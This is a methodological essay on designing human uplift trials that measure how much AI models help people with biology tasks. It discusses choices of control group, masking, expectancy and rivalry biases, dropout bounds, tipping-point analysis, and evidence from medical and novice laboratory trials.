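*An older model* is a suitable comparator when the experts already use AI. If people in the control group keep their usual chatbots, nobody has to go back to working without AI, and fewer people should refuse to take part. The comparison is also relevant to deciding whether to release the new model, because the older one will be available either way.

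Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large total uplift. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if uplift over no AI reached 12 points, and each model adds 4 points to the one before. Three successive trials would each find a gain of only 4 points, yet the third model would have reached the threshold. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Adding up the three results would reveal the total only if the trials used comparable tasks and people. Researchers could measure the total directly by including a third group without AI, but that group's members could again react with rivalry or demoralization.

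*A model without the capability in question* isolates one part of what the AI does. Masurovsky (2020) calls this an "active-ingredient" control in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*. For example, researchers who had built a game to train multitasking gave their control group a version with only one task at a time. A looser "similar-form" control shares the general format but differs in several ways, as when one group plays a computerized card game and the other plays a computerized dice game.

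In a biology trial, the control group could use the same model with its sensitive biology knowledge removed or blocked. The result would help a developer decide whether to restrict that knowledge. It would not measure the benefit of the model's general help with calculation and writing, because both groups would have that help. Participants in the control group would also find out what was missing as soon as they asked about it.

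*A specialist search tool* is credible to experts, who may already trust it more than a chatbot. It helps them find information but not plan or troubleshoot, so they may feel well equipped for only part of the task.

*A human adviser* is the comparator that comes closest to testing whether a model can replace rare specialists, which is the question behind Anthropic's higher risk threshold. But advisers differ in skill, and a trial can hire only a few, so the result depends heavily on who they are. Participants may also hesitate to ask a person the trivial questions they would ask a chatbot. An adviser who knows she is competing with an AI also has the motive that Saretsky attributed to the control teachers in the school experiment. She could try harder and raise the control group's scores, even if the participants don't care who wins.

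### When two models can be masked

Researchers who compare two chatbots can hide which one each participant has. They can truthfully tell participants that everyone in the trial has an AI, which may be the newer or the older model. Both groups then start with the same expectations, without a sham.

This requires one chat window for both models, with no model name and the same features. If only one model accepts photographs, participants will soon know which they have. The answers themselves are harder to disguise:

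- **Style.** A daily user may recognize a model's favourite phrases or layout, or notice that it doesn't know about recent events. Researchers can instruct both models to use one format, but that may change the quality of the answers.
- **Speed.** Researchers can delay the faster model's replies. In a trial that measures time, however, this removes part of the benefit they want to measure.
- **Refusals.** If only one model declines biology questions, its users can guess which it is. Switching off both models' safeguards solves this, but the trial then measures models that the public can't use.

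Models can also change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. Researchers running a masked trial need this information for both models.

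Even when the models are perfectly disguised, participants can see how good the answers are. A participant whose assistant solves a hard problem may conclude that she has the newer model, and guessing gets easier as the real difference between the models grows. Masking therefore works best when the models are similar, the tasks are short and each participant uses only one model. But detecting a small difference between models takes many participants, and experts are scarce.

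Masking also doesn't remove misplaced confidence, and may reverse the direction of its bias. In the earlier example, ordinary checking caught five of the new model's six one-point errors. Suppose the older model makes twelve such errors and ordinary checking catches ten. The new-model group then averages 60 and the older-model group 56, a difference of 4. If the trial makes everyone so overconfident that nobody checks anything, the averages fall to 55 and 46. The difference grows to 9 because skipping checks lowers scores more with the worse model. The same overconfidence would make uplift look too small in a comparison with a control group without AI.

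### Matching expectations on each outcome

Giving the control group a real tool doesn't by itself remove expectancy bias. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that researchers can credit a treatment with its group's greater improvement only when both groups expect the same improvement. Simons gave an example in the University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*. People who train their memory intensively might expect to do better on other memory tests, while a control group that spends the same time doing crosswords or watching DVDs probably won't expect to.

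The two groups' expectations have to match on every outcome the trial measures. Biologists with a specialist database might expect to find sources as well as the AI group, but to do worse at spotting flaws in a plan. Comparing the groups' scores for finding sources would then be fair, but the database group's scores for spotting flaws could still reflect low expectations. An average across both outcomes could hide the mismatch.

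Boot and colleagues tested the idea on video game research. Earlier experiments had found that action games improved attention and perception more than slower games. In two surveys, each with 200 participants, people watched a short clip of either an action game, *Unreal Tournament*, or a control game, *Tetris* or *The Sims*. They then saw descriptions and videos of the tests used in those experiments and said whether they expected playing the game to improve their performance on them.

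They expected more from the action game on exactly the tests where the experiments had found a larger benefit, but not on everything. According to Big Think's *Placebo Effects*, they expected *Tetris* to do more for mentally rotating objects and *The Sims* to do more for storytelling.

This match doesn't show that expectations caused the improvements. People may expect action games to train visual attention because the games do train it, just as they rightly expect lifting weights to strengthen their arms. The people surveyed also hadn't done the training. Simons concluded only that it is premature to call a treatment effective until researchers have ruled out expectations as the cause. In the sham-AI experiments, people often expected to do much better with AI and then did about as well as without it. A mismatch in expectations between groups is therefore a warning of possible bias, but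 its size is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

Few researchers in this field seem to have acted on the warning. Masurovsky reviewed 19 studies of computerized training for older adults, published between 2016 and 2018. Nine had an active control group, all of the looser similar-form type, and four measured expectations. Goncalves et al. (2026) cite nine reviews and opinion papers as suggesting that expectations influence performance in video-game training. Masurovsky's review is one of the papers they cite, but Masurovsky explicitly sets aside the question of whether expectations have that influence.

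### Testing expectations before a trial

Researchers can check a comparator in advance by surveying people who won't take part in the trial. Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, set out a full procedure. They wanted to know whether people expect walking to sharpen the mind more than stretching and toning, the usual comparison in exercise trials. Adapted to an AI trial, the steps would be:

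1. Recruit people like the trial's participants and randomly show each of them one condition, such as the new model or the database.
2. Ask them to summarize it from memory, to check that they understood.
3. Describe and demonstrate each task that the trial will score.
4. After each task, ask whether the tool would improve their performance, and by how much.
5. Compare the answers for each task separately, and change the comparator if they differ.

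Stothart and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 657 people online. They excluded 235 who gave incomplete answers and 251 who had misunderstood the task or knew of research linking exercise to thinking. The remaining 171 read about either walking or stretching and rated the effect they expected it to have on tests of reaction time, memory and switching between tasks. Expectations for walking and stretching didn't differ significantly on any test. Among the 34 people who didn't exercise, more of those who read about stretching than of those who read about walking expected memory to improve. Because that difference favored stretching, it couldn't explain why walkers improve more in actual trials.

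However, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that expectations match. On the switching test, the odds of expecting a benefit were 0.88 times as high for walking as for stretching, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.61. A trial team would do better to decide how large a mismatch it can tolerate and survey enough people to rule out a larger one. If experts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, estimating the mismatch to within 3 points takes about 86 people per condition. Few teams could find that many virologists, so most might have to survey graduate students instead.

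In *Control Group Paradigms in Studies Investigating Acute Effects of Exercise*, Oberste, Hartig and colleagues (2017) compared several candidate controls by randomly assigning 247 healthy people to watch one of eight videos, each showing an exercise session or a control activity. Researchers planning an AI trial could screen an older model, a database and an adviser in the same way before choosing one as the control.

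Such surveys have limits, and Stothart and colleagues acknowledge several of them. Their respondents knew about only one kind of exercise, whereas people in a real trial may know what the other group is getting and expect less as a result. Expectations may also change as people use the treatment. Excluding people who already know about the treatment would make no sense in an AI trial, because nearly every expert has heard about chatbots.

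If expectations don't match, Boot suggests misleading participants so that the control group expects more than the treatment group. Any advantage the treatment group still has can't be due to higher expectations. This approach suits a company that wants to prove its product works, but it could be dangerous in a trial of misuse risk because it would make uplift look too small. NCTQ's *Say what?* lists two other remedies from the same paper: showing that expectations can't affect the outcome and choosing a different design.

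### Making the control group easier to accept

Some designs leave the control group without AI and try to soften its reaction to not having it. The organisers of Look AHEAD, a US trial of weight loss in 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes, planned for a similar reaction from the start. *The development and description of the comparison group* (2011) reports that they ran focus groups in which people imagined being assigned to the comparison programme. These people were eager to join the trial, but the idea of that assignment made them disappointed, angry and frustrated.

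The organisers responded by adding information about weight loss to the comparison programme, but not the individual coaching the other group received. They called the programme "Diabetes Support and Education". Its members had a regular group leader, small gifts, at least 13 contacts a year and a first-year session where they could discuss their assignment. Staff regularly reminded them how important their role was. After four years, the comparison group's retention was only slightly lower than the treatment group's. The trial had no comparison group without these extras, so it can't show that they kept retention high. Retention is also a poor guide to effort, and average attendance fell from 2.9 sessions in the first year to 1.1 in the fourth.

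An AI trial could give both groups the same number of check-ins and offer the control group a useful workshop on something unrelated to the task. If the workshop improved the control group's scores, it would become an active comparator.

**Later access.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends promising the control group access to AI after the study. This may reduce resentment, but it can also encourage people to wait, as many of the Swedish smokers did. A biologist can't postpone a 16-hour exercise, but a developer who chooses her own tasks can save the tedious ones until she gets the AI, which would distort the results. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using companies' phased roll-outs, in which some staff get a tool before others anyway. Waiting is normal in a roll-out, so it may cause less resentment than losing a random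 draw. If the model under study is too dangerous to release, the organisers could promise a subscription to a public one instead.

**Participants with no preference.** Everyone who joins a randomized trial agrees to accept either group, but some join only because they hope to get AI. Organisers could ask about preferences beforehand and enrol only people who don't mind which group they get. That should reduce disappointment, but it would exclude many heavy users of AI, so the measured uplift may be too low for experts in general, as with METR's refusals.

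**Preference designs** let some participants choose whether they get AI. In the simplest version, people with a strong preference get their choice and researchers randomize the rest. This avoids disappointing those with a strong preference, but only the randomized part gives a fair comparison, and that part may be tiny if most experts want AI.

A *two-stage* design randomly selects half of the participants to choose whether they use AI and randomly assigns the other half to an AI or control group. Suppose 80% of the choosers take AI and average 62, while the other 20% work without it and average 50. In the randomly assigned half, the AI group averages 61 and the control group 46. About 80% of those controls must also have wanted AI. If the remaining 20% average 50, like the choosers who declined AI, the disappointed 80% must average 45, because 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 50 = 46. The same arithmetic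 gives an average of 57 for people who got AI without wanting it. People who want AI therefore score 17 points higher with it than without it (62 − 45), and people who don't want it score 7 points higher (57 − 50).

Disappointment could explain why the first figure is higher, but so could skill, since people who want AI may be better at using it. The calculation also magnifies chance errors, so it would be useless with a dozen experts. If the AI group's average is off by 1 point, the estimate of 57 is off by 5.

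### Separation, wording and pay

Control participants can't compete with or envy a group they don't know about. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended staggered schedules and dispersed recruitment to keep the groups apart. These measures stop people from sharing AI output, but participants may still learn from the consent form that another group has AI. To prevent that, organisers would have to invite everyone to a study of how scientists plan experiments and tell each person only about her own working conditions.

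The control group would then resemble Hnilo's villages where nobody had heard of the soil-testing programme. Its members might still miss their usual chatbots, but they wouldn't know that they had lost a draw. This design wouldn't remove the AI group's expectations. An ethics board might object to hiding half of the design from participants, and in a small field participants may talk to each other. Organisers would also have to get participants' consent before telling them their conditions, or AI enthusiasts would drop out of the control group only.

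Neutral wording is easier to arrange. Masurovsky describes a study in which Foroughi and colleagues used two advertisements to recruit people for the same mental training. One promised "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement" and the other only invited people to take part in a study. People who answered the first did better on tests after training and believed more strongly that intelligence can change, although the groups were similar in intelligence and motivation and did equally well in the training. The study can't show whether the first advertisement raised people's expectations or attracted different people.

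An invitation to "test the power of AI" could have both effects in an uplift trial. Organisers can describe the study as a comparison of working methods and avoid the word "control". They still have to tell participants about any AI involvement, so neutral wording can't hide the fact that a chatbot is AI.

Paying both groups by the same rules can still demoralize the controls. Suppose everyone who scores at least 60 earns a bonus. People with AI average 60, so they have a good reason to try a little harder, while controls who expect to score 50 may decide that the bonus is out of reach. A fixed payment per point rewards extra effort in both groups. A prize for the best score in each group also gives both groups a fair chance, whereas a single prize for the best score overall may lead controls to compete with the AI group or give up.

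Even with equal pay, the AI group may work harder if the tool makes each extra hour more productive. The difference due to this extra work is part of the tool's effect, as in Aldashev and colleagues' model.

### Randomizing sites or cases

Researchers can also assign AI to whole laboratories instead of individuals. Controls then don't work beside colleagues who have AI and can't borrow their access. But rivalry may persist, because a laboratory may care more about beating another laboratory than a scientist cares about beating a stranger.

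The larger drawback of assigning whole laboratories is lower precision, because people in the same laboratory tend to perform alike. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each laboratory and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between laboratories. With six people per laboratory and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so 60 scientists in ten laboratories provide only as much information as 30 assigned individually.

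At the other extreme, researchers can randomize single cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person without a deposit. A scoring system estimates the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime, and recommends cash bail or release. The researchers gave the judge this recommendation in a random subset of hearings, 948 of the 1,891 they analysed.

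The judge agreed with the system's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% after seeing it. But the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. A trial that recorded only whether people followed the advice would not have shown whether their decisions became more accurate.

This design has no control group of judges, so no judge has a better-equipped rival to compete with or resent. But the judge knows in each case whether there is a recommendation, and could read the file more carefully when there isn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the trial "single-blinded" because the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. This keeps that knowledge from affecting the later behaviour that the researchers use to assess the decision, but it doesn't equalize the judge's effort between cases with and without a recommendation.

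The method also assumes that one case doesn't affect the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this more plausible by analysing only first arrests. Still, a judge who has read hundreds of recommendations may start to reason like the scoring system even in cases that come without a recommendation. A biologist could learn from a chatbot in the same way, and faster, because the chatbot explains its answers. Case-level randomization therefore suits short, separate decisions better than a long plan in which each step builds on the last.

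### Experts who work both with and without AI

In a *crossover* trial, each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and researchers randomize the order. Comparing each expert with herself removes the effect of stable differences in ability, which are a serious problem in small groups.

Suppose experts' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each expert's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 5. If a trial gives AI to 10 experts and not to 10 others, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the estimated effect is 5 points. If all 20 experts instead do one task with AI and one without, and AI helps them all equally, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. The tasks must be equally hard, or researchers must randomize which task each expert does with AI.

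A crossover doesn't make anyone less aware of the AI, and it may sharpen the contrast because each person works under both conditions and can easily tell which one should produce the better score. Stothart and colleagues worried that people who can compare two treatments may expect more from the one that sounds better. An expert might also try to prove that she doesn't need AI, or try less hard without it because she thinks the study should find that she does worse.

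The first task may also affect scores on the second, which is called *carry-over*. Suppose experts score 50 unaided and 60 with AI, but those who have just lost AI score 46, perhaps because they give up sooner. If half the experts work unaided first and half work unaided second, the unaided average is 48 and the trial reports an uplift of 12 instead of 10. If experts instead learn something from the AI that adds 4 points to their next score, the unaided average is 52 and the reported uplift is 8.

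A break of several days may help people recover from losing the AI, but it won't make them forget what they learned. Researchers can avoid carry-over by analysing only the first task, but they then have an ordinary two-group trial with a large standard error, in which the controls know they will get AI later.

Experts may also put more effort into one condition than the other. If they can choose when to work, as METR's developers could, they may do the unaided task while they are fresh, or rush through it to get to the task with AI. Fixed tasks and working hours prevent the most obvious forms of this, but an expert can still try less hard when working without AI.

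### The designs compared

The table compares each design with an ordinary trial whose control group has only the internet. The entries are based mostly on the reasoning above, because hardly any of these designs have been tested directly in an AI trial.

| Design | Expectancy effects | Misplaced confidence | Rivalry | Demoralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, openly described | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces |
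| Two masked models | Reduces | Leaves, but may reverse the bias | Reduces | Reduces |
| Same model without one capability | Reduces until participants notice | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces until participants notice |
| Specialist search tool | Reduces where expectations match | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
| Human adviser | Reduces where expectations match | Leaves | Worsens if the adviser competes | Reduces |
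| Later access to AI | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces, but worsens if work can wait |
| Only people content with either group | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
| Two-stage preference design | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces only among choosers |
| Groups unaware of each other | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces |
| Neutral wording | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Equal pay per point and equal staff contact | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
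| Randomizing sites | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces within sites | Reduces within sites |
| Randomizing cases | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces, but worsens if people can avoid unaided cases |
| Crossover | Worsens | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces, but worsens if people can avoid unaided tasks |

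## Measuring the bias and its possible size in biology trials

Researchers can't calculate exactly how much knowing who had AI biased a trial, because they have no group that worked in a neutral state of mind. But they can record how participants reacted, work out how strong a reaction would have to be to change the conclusion, and judge whether a reaction that strong is likely.

### What to record

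| What to record | When | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score with AI and without it, and preferred group | Before assignment | How much each person expects AI to help, and who is likely to be disappointed |
| New forecast, disappointment and determination to do well | Minutes after learning the assignment | How the news changed hopes and motivation |
| Working time and breaks | Throughout, from computer logs | Skipped breaks or early stopping |
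| Saved drafts | Throughout | How much people revised and checked |
| Unfinished sections, with the reason | At the end | Whether people gave up, ran out of time or didn't know how to continue |
| Confidence in each answer | On submission, before anyone sees a score | Misplaced confidence |

Participants have to make their first forecast before they are assigned to groups, because those in the control group may later play down the value of something they have been denied. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, when participants had been working in their groups for several days. The two groups had similar attitudes to AI at that point, but the surveys can't show whether learning the assignment had changed those attitudes.

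Repeated measurements help show when a difference arose. Zhang and colleagues asked participants every 30 minutes for their best answer so far and their confidence in it. If the AI group is already well ahead at the first checkpoint, controls giving up later can't fully explain the difference.

Working time is easy to log but hard to interpret. A control participant may work longer because she wants to beat the AI group, or because the job takes longer without AI. Asking her how determined she felt can help to separate the two, although some people won't admit to feeling competitive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, advise observers to document how participants use the AI rather than infer what they are thinking or feeling. That is sensible, but researchers can still ask participants directly. The questions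 should be few, neutral and the same for both groups, since a long questionnaire about disappointment could itself make people feel unfairly treated.

### Why adjusting for effort can mislead

If one group worked longer, comparing only people who worked the same number of hours can create a new bias.

Suppose neither AI nor extra hours affect scores. Half of each group are strong biologists who score 60, and the other half are weaker biologists who score 40. With AI, everyone works for 12 hours because the work is more pleasant. Without it, the strong biologists still work for 12 hours, but the weaker ones stop after 8.

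| People compared | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only those who worked 12 hours | 50 | 60 | −10 |

Comparing everyone in the two groups correctly finds no effect. Comparing only the people who worked for 12 hours makes AI look harmful, because those with AI include both strong and weak biologists, while those without it are all strong. Random assignment made the whole groups comparable, but not the people within them who chose to work for 12 hours. A regression that adjusts for hours has the same problem. Adjusting for ability as well would solve it in this example, but in a real trial the people who keep going also differ in ways that nobody has measured.

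People may work longer because AI makes each hour more productive, so adjusting for effort can also remove part of AI's benefit.

Researchers can safely adjust for skill and expectations recorded before assignment, because the assignment can't have changed them. They should report effort after assignment separately for each group, and use it to judge how large the bias might be. To find out how much extra time raises scores, they could randomly give some participants 12 hours and others 16. If the extra four hours raise scores by 4 points, working two more hours by skipping breaks probably adds about 2. This wouldn't measure the effect of rivalry that makes people concentrate harder without working longer.

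### Why a larger trial doesn't remove the bias

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 15 × √(2/*n*). This error shrinks as the groups grow, but a bias from rivalry stays the same. In the table, AI adds 10 points, rivalry adds 4 points to the control group's average, and the AI group doesn't react to its assignment. The measured difference will therefore be 6 points on average, however many people are in the trial.

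| People per group | Standard error | Bias from rivalry | 95% interval around a result of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.1 | −4 | −7.9 to 19.9 |
| 30 | 3.9 | −4 | −1.6 to 13.6 |
| 300 | 1.2 | −4 | 3.6 to 8.4 |

The intervals from the two smaller trials include the true effect of 10. The largest trial's interval excludes it, so readers would be more confident in a wrong estimate. Biology trials are often closer in size to the smallest trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial by Anthropic with 8 to 10 people per group, where chance could easily have affected the result more than rivalry.

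A stricter test of significance doesn't help either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. If AI had no effect and rivalry added 4 points to the control group's scores, a trial with 300 people per group would typically show, falsely, that AI *lowers* scores by 4 points, with p = 0.001, which passes the stricter test. The guidelines also require sensitivity analyses, which check whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions and are more useful against this kind of bias.

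### How much bias would change the decision

A *tipping-point analysis* works out how large a bias would have to be to reverse a conclusion. In the running example with rivalry, the AI group averages 63 and the control group 54, so the measured uplift is 9. The developer will add safeguards if the uplift over people working normally without AI reaches 12 points, but it doesn't know how the controls reacted.

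If rivalry raised the control group's average by 3 points or more, the uplift that matters to the developer is at least 12 points, and the developer should add the safeguards. The average would rise by 3 points if every control scored 3 points above her usual level, or if a quarter of them scored 12 points above theirs and the rest scored as usual.

The trial may also have temporarily changed the AI group's performance. Enthusiasm that fades after the trial makes the uplift look too large, and overconfidence caused by the trial makes it look too small. The table shows the measured 9-point uplift corrected for different combinations of reactions.

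| Temporary effect on the AI group | Demoralization takes 4 from controls | Controls work normally | Rivalry adds 4 to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm adds 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| No effect | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Overconfidence takes 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Only three of the nine combinations reach 12. Rivalry doesn't change the decision if temporary enthusiasm also caused some of the AI group's success, but overconfidence in the AI group changes it even if the controls worked normally.

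The analysis should also allow for chance. With 300 people per group, the 95% interval around a measured uplift of 9 points runs from 6.6 to 11.4. At the top of that interval, a bias of 0.6 points would be enough to change the decision. With 30 per group, the interval runs from 1.4 to 16.6, so the decision would be in doubt even without bias.

Given the tipping point in this example, the researchers need to debate whether rivalry could plausibly have added 3 points. The tipping point doesn't show how much bias occurred. They should choose the decision rule and the range of plausible reactions before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose a range that protects their preferred conclusion.

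### Bounds for missing scores

When more people leave one group than the other, researchers can calculate the highest and lowest uplift that the missing people's possible scores would allow.

Suppose each group starts with 40 people. In the AI group, 36 finish and average 63 points. In the control group, 28 finish and average 54, so the difference among finishers is 9 points.

The most cautious method fills in the most extreme scores possible. If the four people missing from the AI group had scored 0 and the 12 missing controls had scored 100, the averages would have been 56.7 for the AI group and 67.8 for the controls, so AI would have lowered scores by 11.1 points. With those scores reversed, AI would have raised scores by 28.9 points. The difference the trial would have found if everyone had finished must lie between these bounds, but they are too wide to be useful.

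The economist David Lee proposed a method that gives a narrower range in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009). In an AI trial, the method assumes that having AI never makes anyone less likely to finish. The AI group's 36 finishers would then consist of about 28 people who would have finished in either group and 8 who finished only because they had AI. Nobody knows which 8 these are, so the researchers first assume they were the top 8 scorers, then assume they were the bottom 8. Suppose that the top 8 finishers in the AI group scored 75, the middle 20 scored 63 and the bottom 8 scored 51.

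| AI group's finishers | AI average | Control average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Without the 8 highest | 59.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 |
| Without the 8 lowest | 66.4 | 54.0 | 12.4 |

For people who would finish in either group, the difference is between 5.6 and 12.4 points, before allowing for chance. The upper bound is above the developer's threshold of 12, so dropout alone could change the decision. The assumption fails if some experts leave *because* they have been told to use AI. The method also deals only with missing scores, so it can't detect a discouraged control who stays and hands in a poor plan.

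### What medical trials suggest about the size of the bias

Medical researchers have tried to measure the bias that arises when patients know their treatment, and two large reviews seem to disagree. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) covered 12 trials with 3,869 patients. Each trial had randomly assigned patients to either a part where they knew their treatment or a part where they didn't. For outcomes that patients reported themselves, the treatment's apparent benefit was 0.56 standard deviations larger when they knew what they were getting (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71). That would be 8.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

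The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found little difference on average between blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. It covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. For patient-reported outcomes, the odds ratios in trials with unblinded patients were 0.91 times those in trials with blinded patients (95% interval 0.61 to 1.34). A figure below 1 means that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. By a standard conversion, the 0.91 ratio is an exaggeration of about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on the same scale. The interval runs from an exaggeration of 4.1 points to an understatement of 2.4.

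The reviews conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared patients within the same trial, so random assignment kept other differences from biasing the result. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which may also have differed in their patients, doses or quality, and those differences could have hidden a bias or created one.

The treatments also differed. Ten of the 12 trials in the earlier review tested acupuncture, and their bias averaged 0.63 standard deviations. In the other two it averaged 0.17, with an interval that included zero. The smaller figure is about 2.6 points, well within MetaBLIND's range. The two reviews are therefore compatible if knowing one's treatment causes a large bias in acupuncture trials and a much smaller one in most others. Large biases in opposite directions could also cancel out in MetaBLIND's average.

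Neither review measured how well people perform a skilled task. Patients who hope for relief may report less pain without being any healthier, whereas biologists don't grade their own plans. Two trials in the earlier review also had observer-reported outcomes, which showed no sign of exaggeration. MetaBLIND found almost no average difference for outcomes assessed by blinded observers (ratio 0.98), although the interval was again wide. This suggests that blinded grading removes much of the problem. But trying harder can often improve a biologist's plan, while it rarely improves a patient's test result.

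The earlier review also found signs that control patients behaved differently when they knew they were controls. They were 1.79 times as likely to drop out and seemed more likely to seek other treatments, though the second difference could be due to chance. Both reactions could occur in an AI trial.

If knowing the assignment had as large an effect in the running example as in the 12 medical trials, the measured uplift of 9 points would shrink to 0.6. With MetaBLIND's average effect, it would shrink to 8.2. At the end of MetaBLIND's interval where unblinded trials understate the benefit, it would rise to 11.4, still below the threshold of 12. The medical evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about exaggerated uplift than about rivalry hiding a tool's danger. It can't rule out rivalry among experts, who are more likely than patients to see a trial as a test of their professional ability.

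### The laboratory trials with novices

The table lists four biology trials in which some people had AI and others had only the internet.

| Trial | People | Main result | Blinding | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks | Graders and analysts, not participants | Hourly, with a completion bonus |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | 3 of 5 with AI and 1 of 5 without succeeded at the first attempt | Participants knew their group, and staff helped them | Not described |
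| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy of over 17% with AI and about 5% without | Automated annotators of written answers, not participants | Hourly |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 biologists with PhD-level training | 4.3 critical errors with AI, and significantly better protocols than without it | Not described | Not described |

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, rivalry could not have hidden a large uplift on the main measure because so few controls succeeded. If all five successful controls would have failed without rivalry, the control group's success rate would have been zero and the uplift 5.2 percentage points. The team had designed the trial to detect an uplift of 21.6 points, and a 5.2-point uplift would have just missed significance on their one-sided test (p = 0.06).

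Misplaced confidence could have hidden a much larger benefit from AI, because 73 of the 77 people with AI failed. People with AI made their first request for cloning materials sooner than controls did, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. The models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Some participants may have trusted the answers too readily because they were in a trial of AI, which would be a bias. Others probably didn't know enough to spot the errors and would have made the same mistakes outside the trial, so those mistakes aren't part of the bias.

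Demoralization matters more for one of the secondary results. In the cell culture task, 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 controls (p = 0.059). Ten more successful controls would have closed the gap. The trial offers some evidence against demoralization on that scale, since both groups rated their effort at 5.7 on average in the first week. In the last week the ratings were 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without, and the controls were only slightly more frustrated. But participants rated only the tasks they said they had worked on, so anyone who had abandoned cell culture gave no rating for it. Controls also had limited opportunity to work harder out of rivalry, because sessions had fixed hours and the organisers banned studying at home.

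Dropout is unlikely to have changed the main result. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions, and none of them completed the core tasks. If all 13 would have succeeded by staying and none of the 12 would have, AI would have raised the success rate by 16 percentage points. If only the 12 would have succeeded, AI would have lowered it by 17 points. Neither extreme is realistic, because only 7% of those who stayed succeeded. At that rate, about one more person in each group would have succeeded.

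Chance is the bigger problem for this trial. The 95% interval for the difference in success ran from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory was far smaller. Participants had to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to produce a protein. Two more successes in the control group would have erased the difference between the groups, so demoralization among the controls, enthusiasm in the AI group, or chance could account for it. Rivalry and misplaced confidence would more likely have reduced the difference. Participants worked in isolation, so they had little opportunity to compare themselves with the other group. However, an expert helped anyone who got stuck, which may have made the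 uplift look smaller by helping controls who would otherwise have failed to succeed. The researchers warn against treating the controls' success as a true baseline, and call their study a pilot without the statistical power to establish uplift.

They also recommend dividing a laboratory task into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. This would help measure bias, because someone in the control group who failed an early segment would still provide evidence about her effort and ability in later ones.

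### The computer-based trial with novices

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as being for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high, which is still a large effect.

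Demoralization could explain the whole difference between the groups only if the controls would have scored about 17% without it, and it had reduced their correct answers by roughly 70%. Nothing in the medical trials or the sham-AI experiments suggests such a strong reaction. On the tests where participants had to select every correct option, the AI group was also closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so controls giving up late can't explain the whole difference.

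In a long virology exercise, everyone received a published paper that contained much of the information they needed. Controls scored 58% and people with AI 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. If being denied AI had badly discouraged the controls, they should have done worse on this task too. But in one of the coding tasks, which drew on the same pool of people with programming experience, the AI group scored 78% and the control group 17%. AI seems to have helped most where it could supply something participants lacked. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each task had only about 15 participants and most people did only one.

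Participants were paid by the hour, so they could decide how hard to try, and they could stop once they felt they were no longer making progress. Signs of frustration were more common in the written answers of people with AI than in those of the controls, which doesn't suggest that the controls were especially resentful. But people with AI also wrote longer answers, which gave them more chances to complain.

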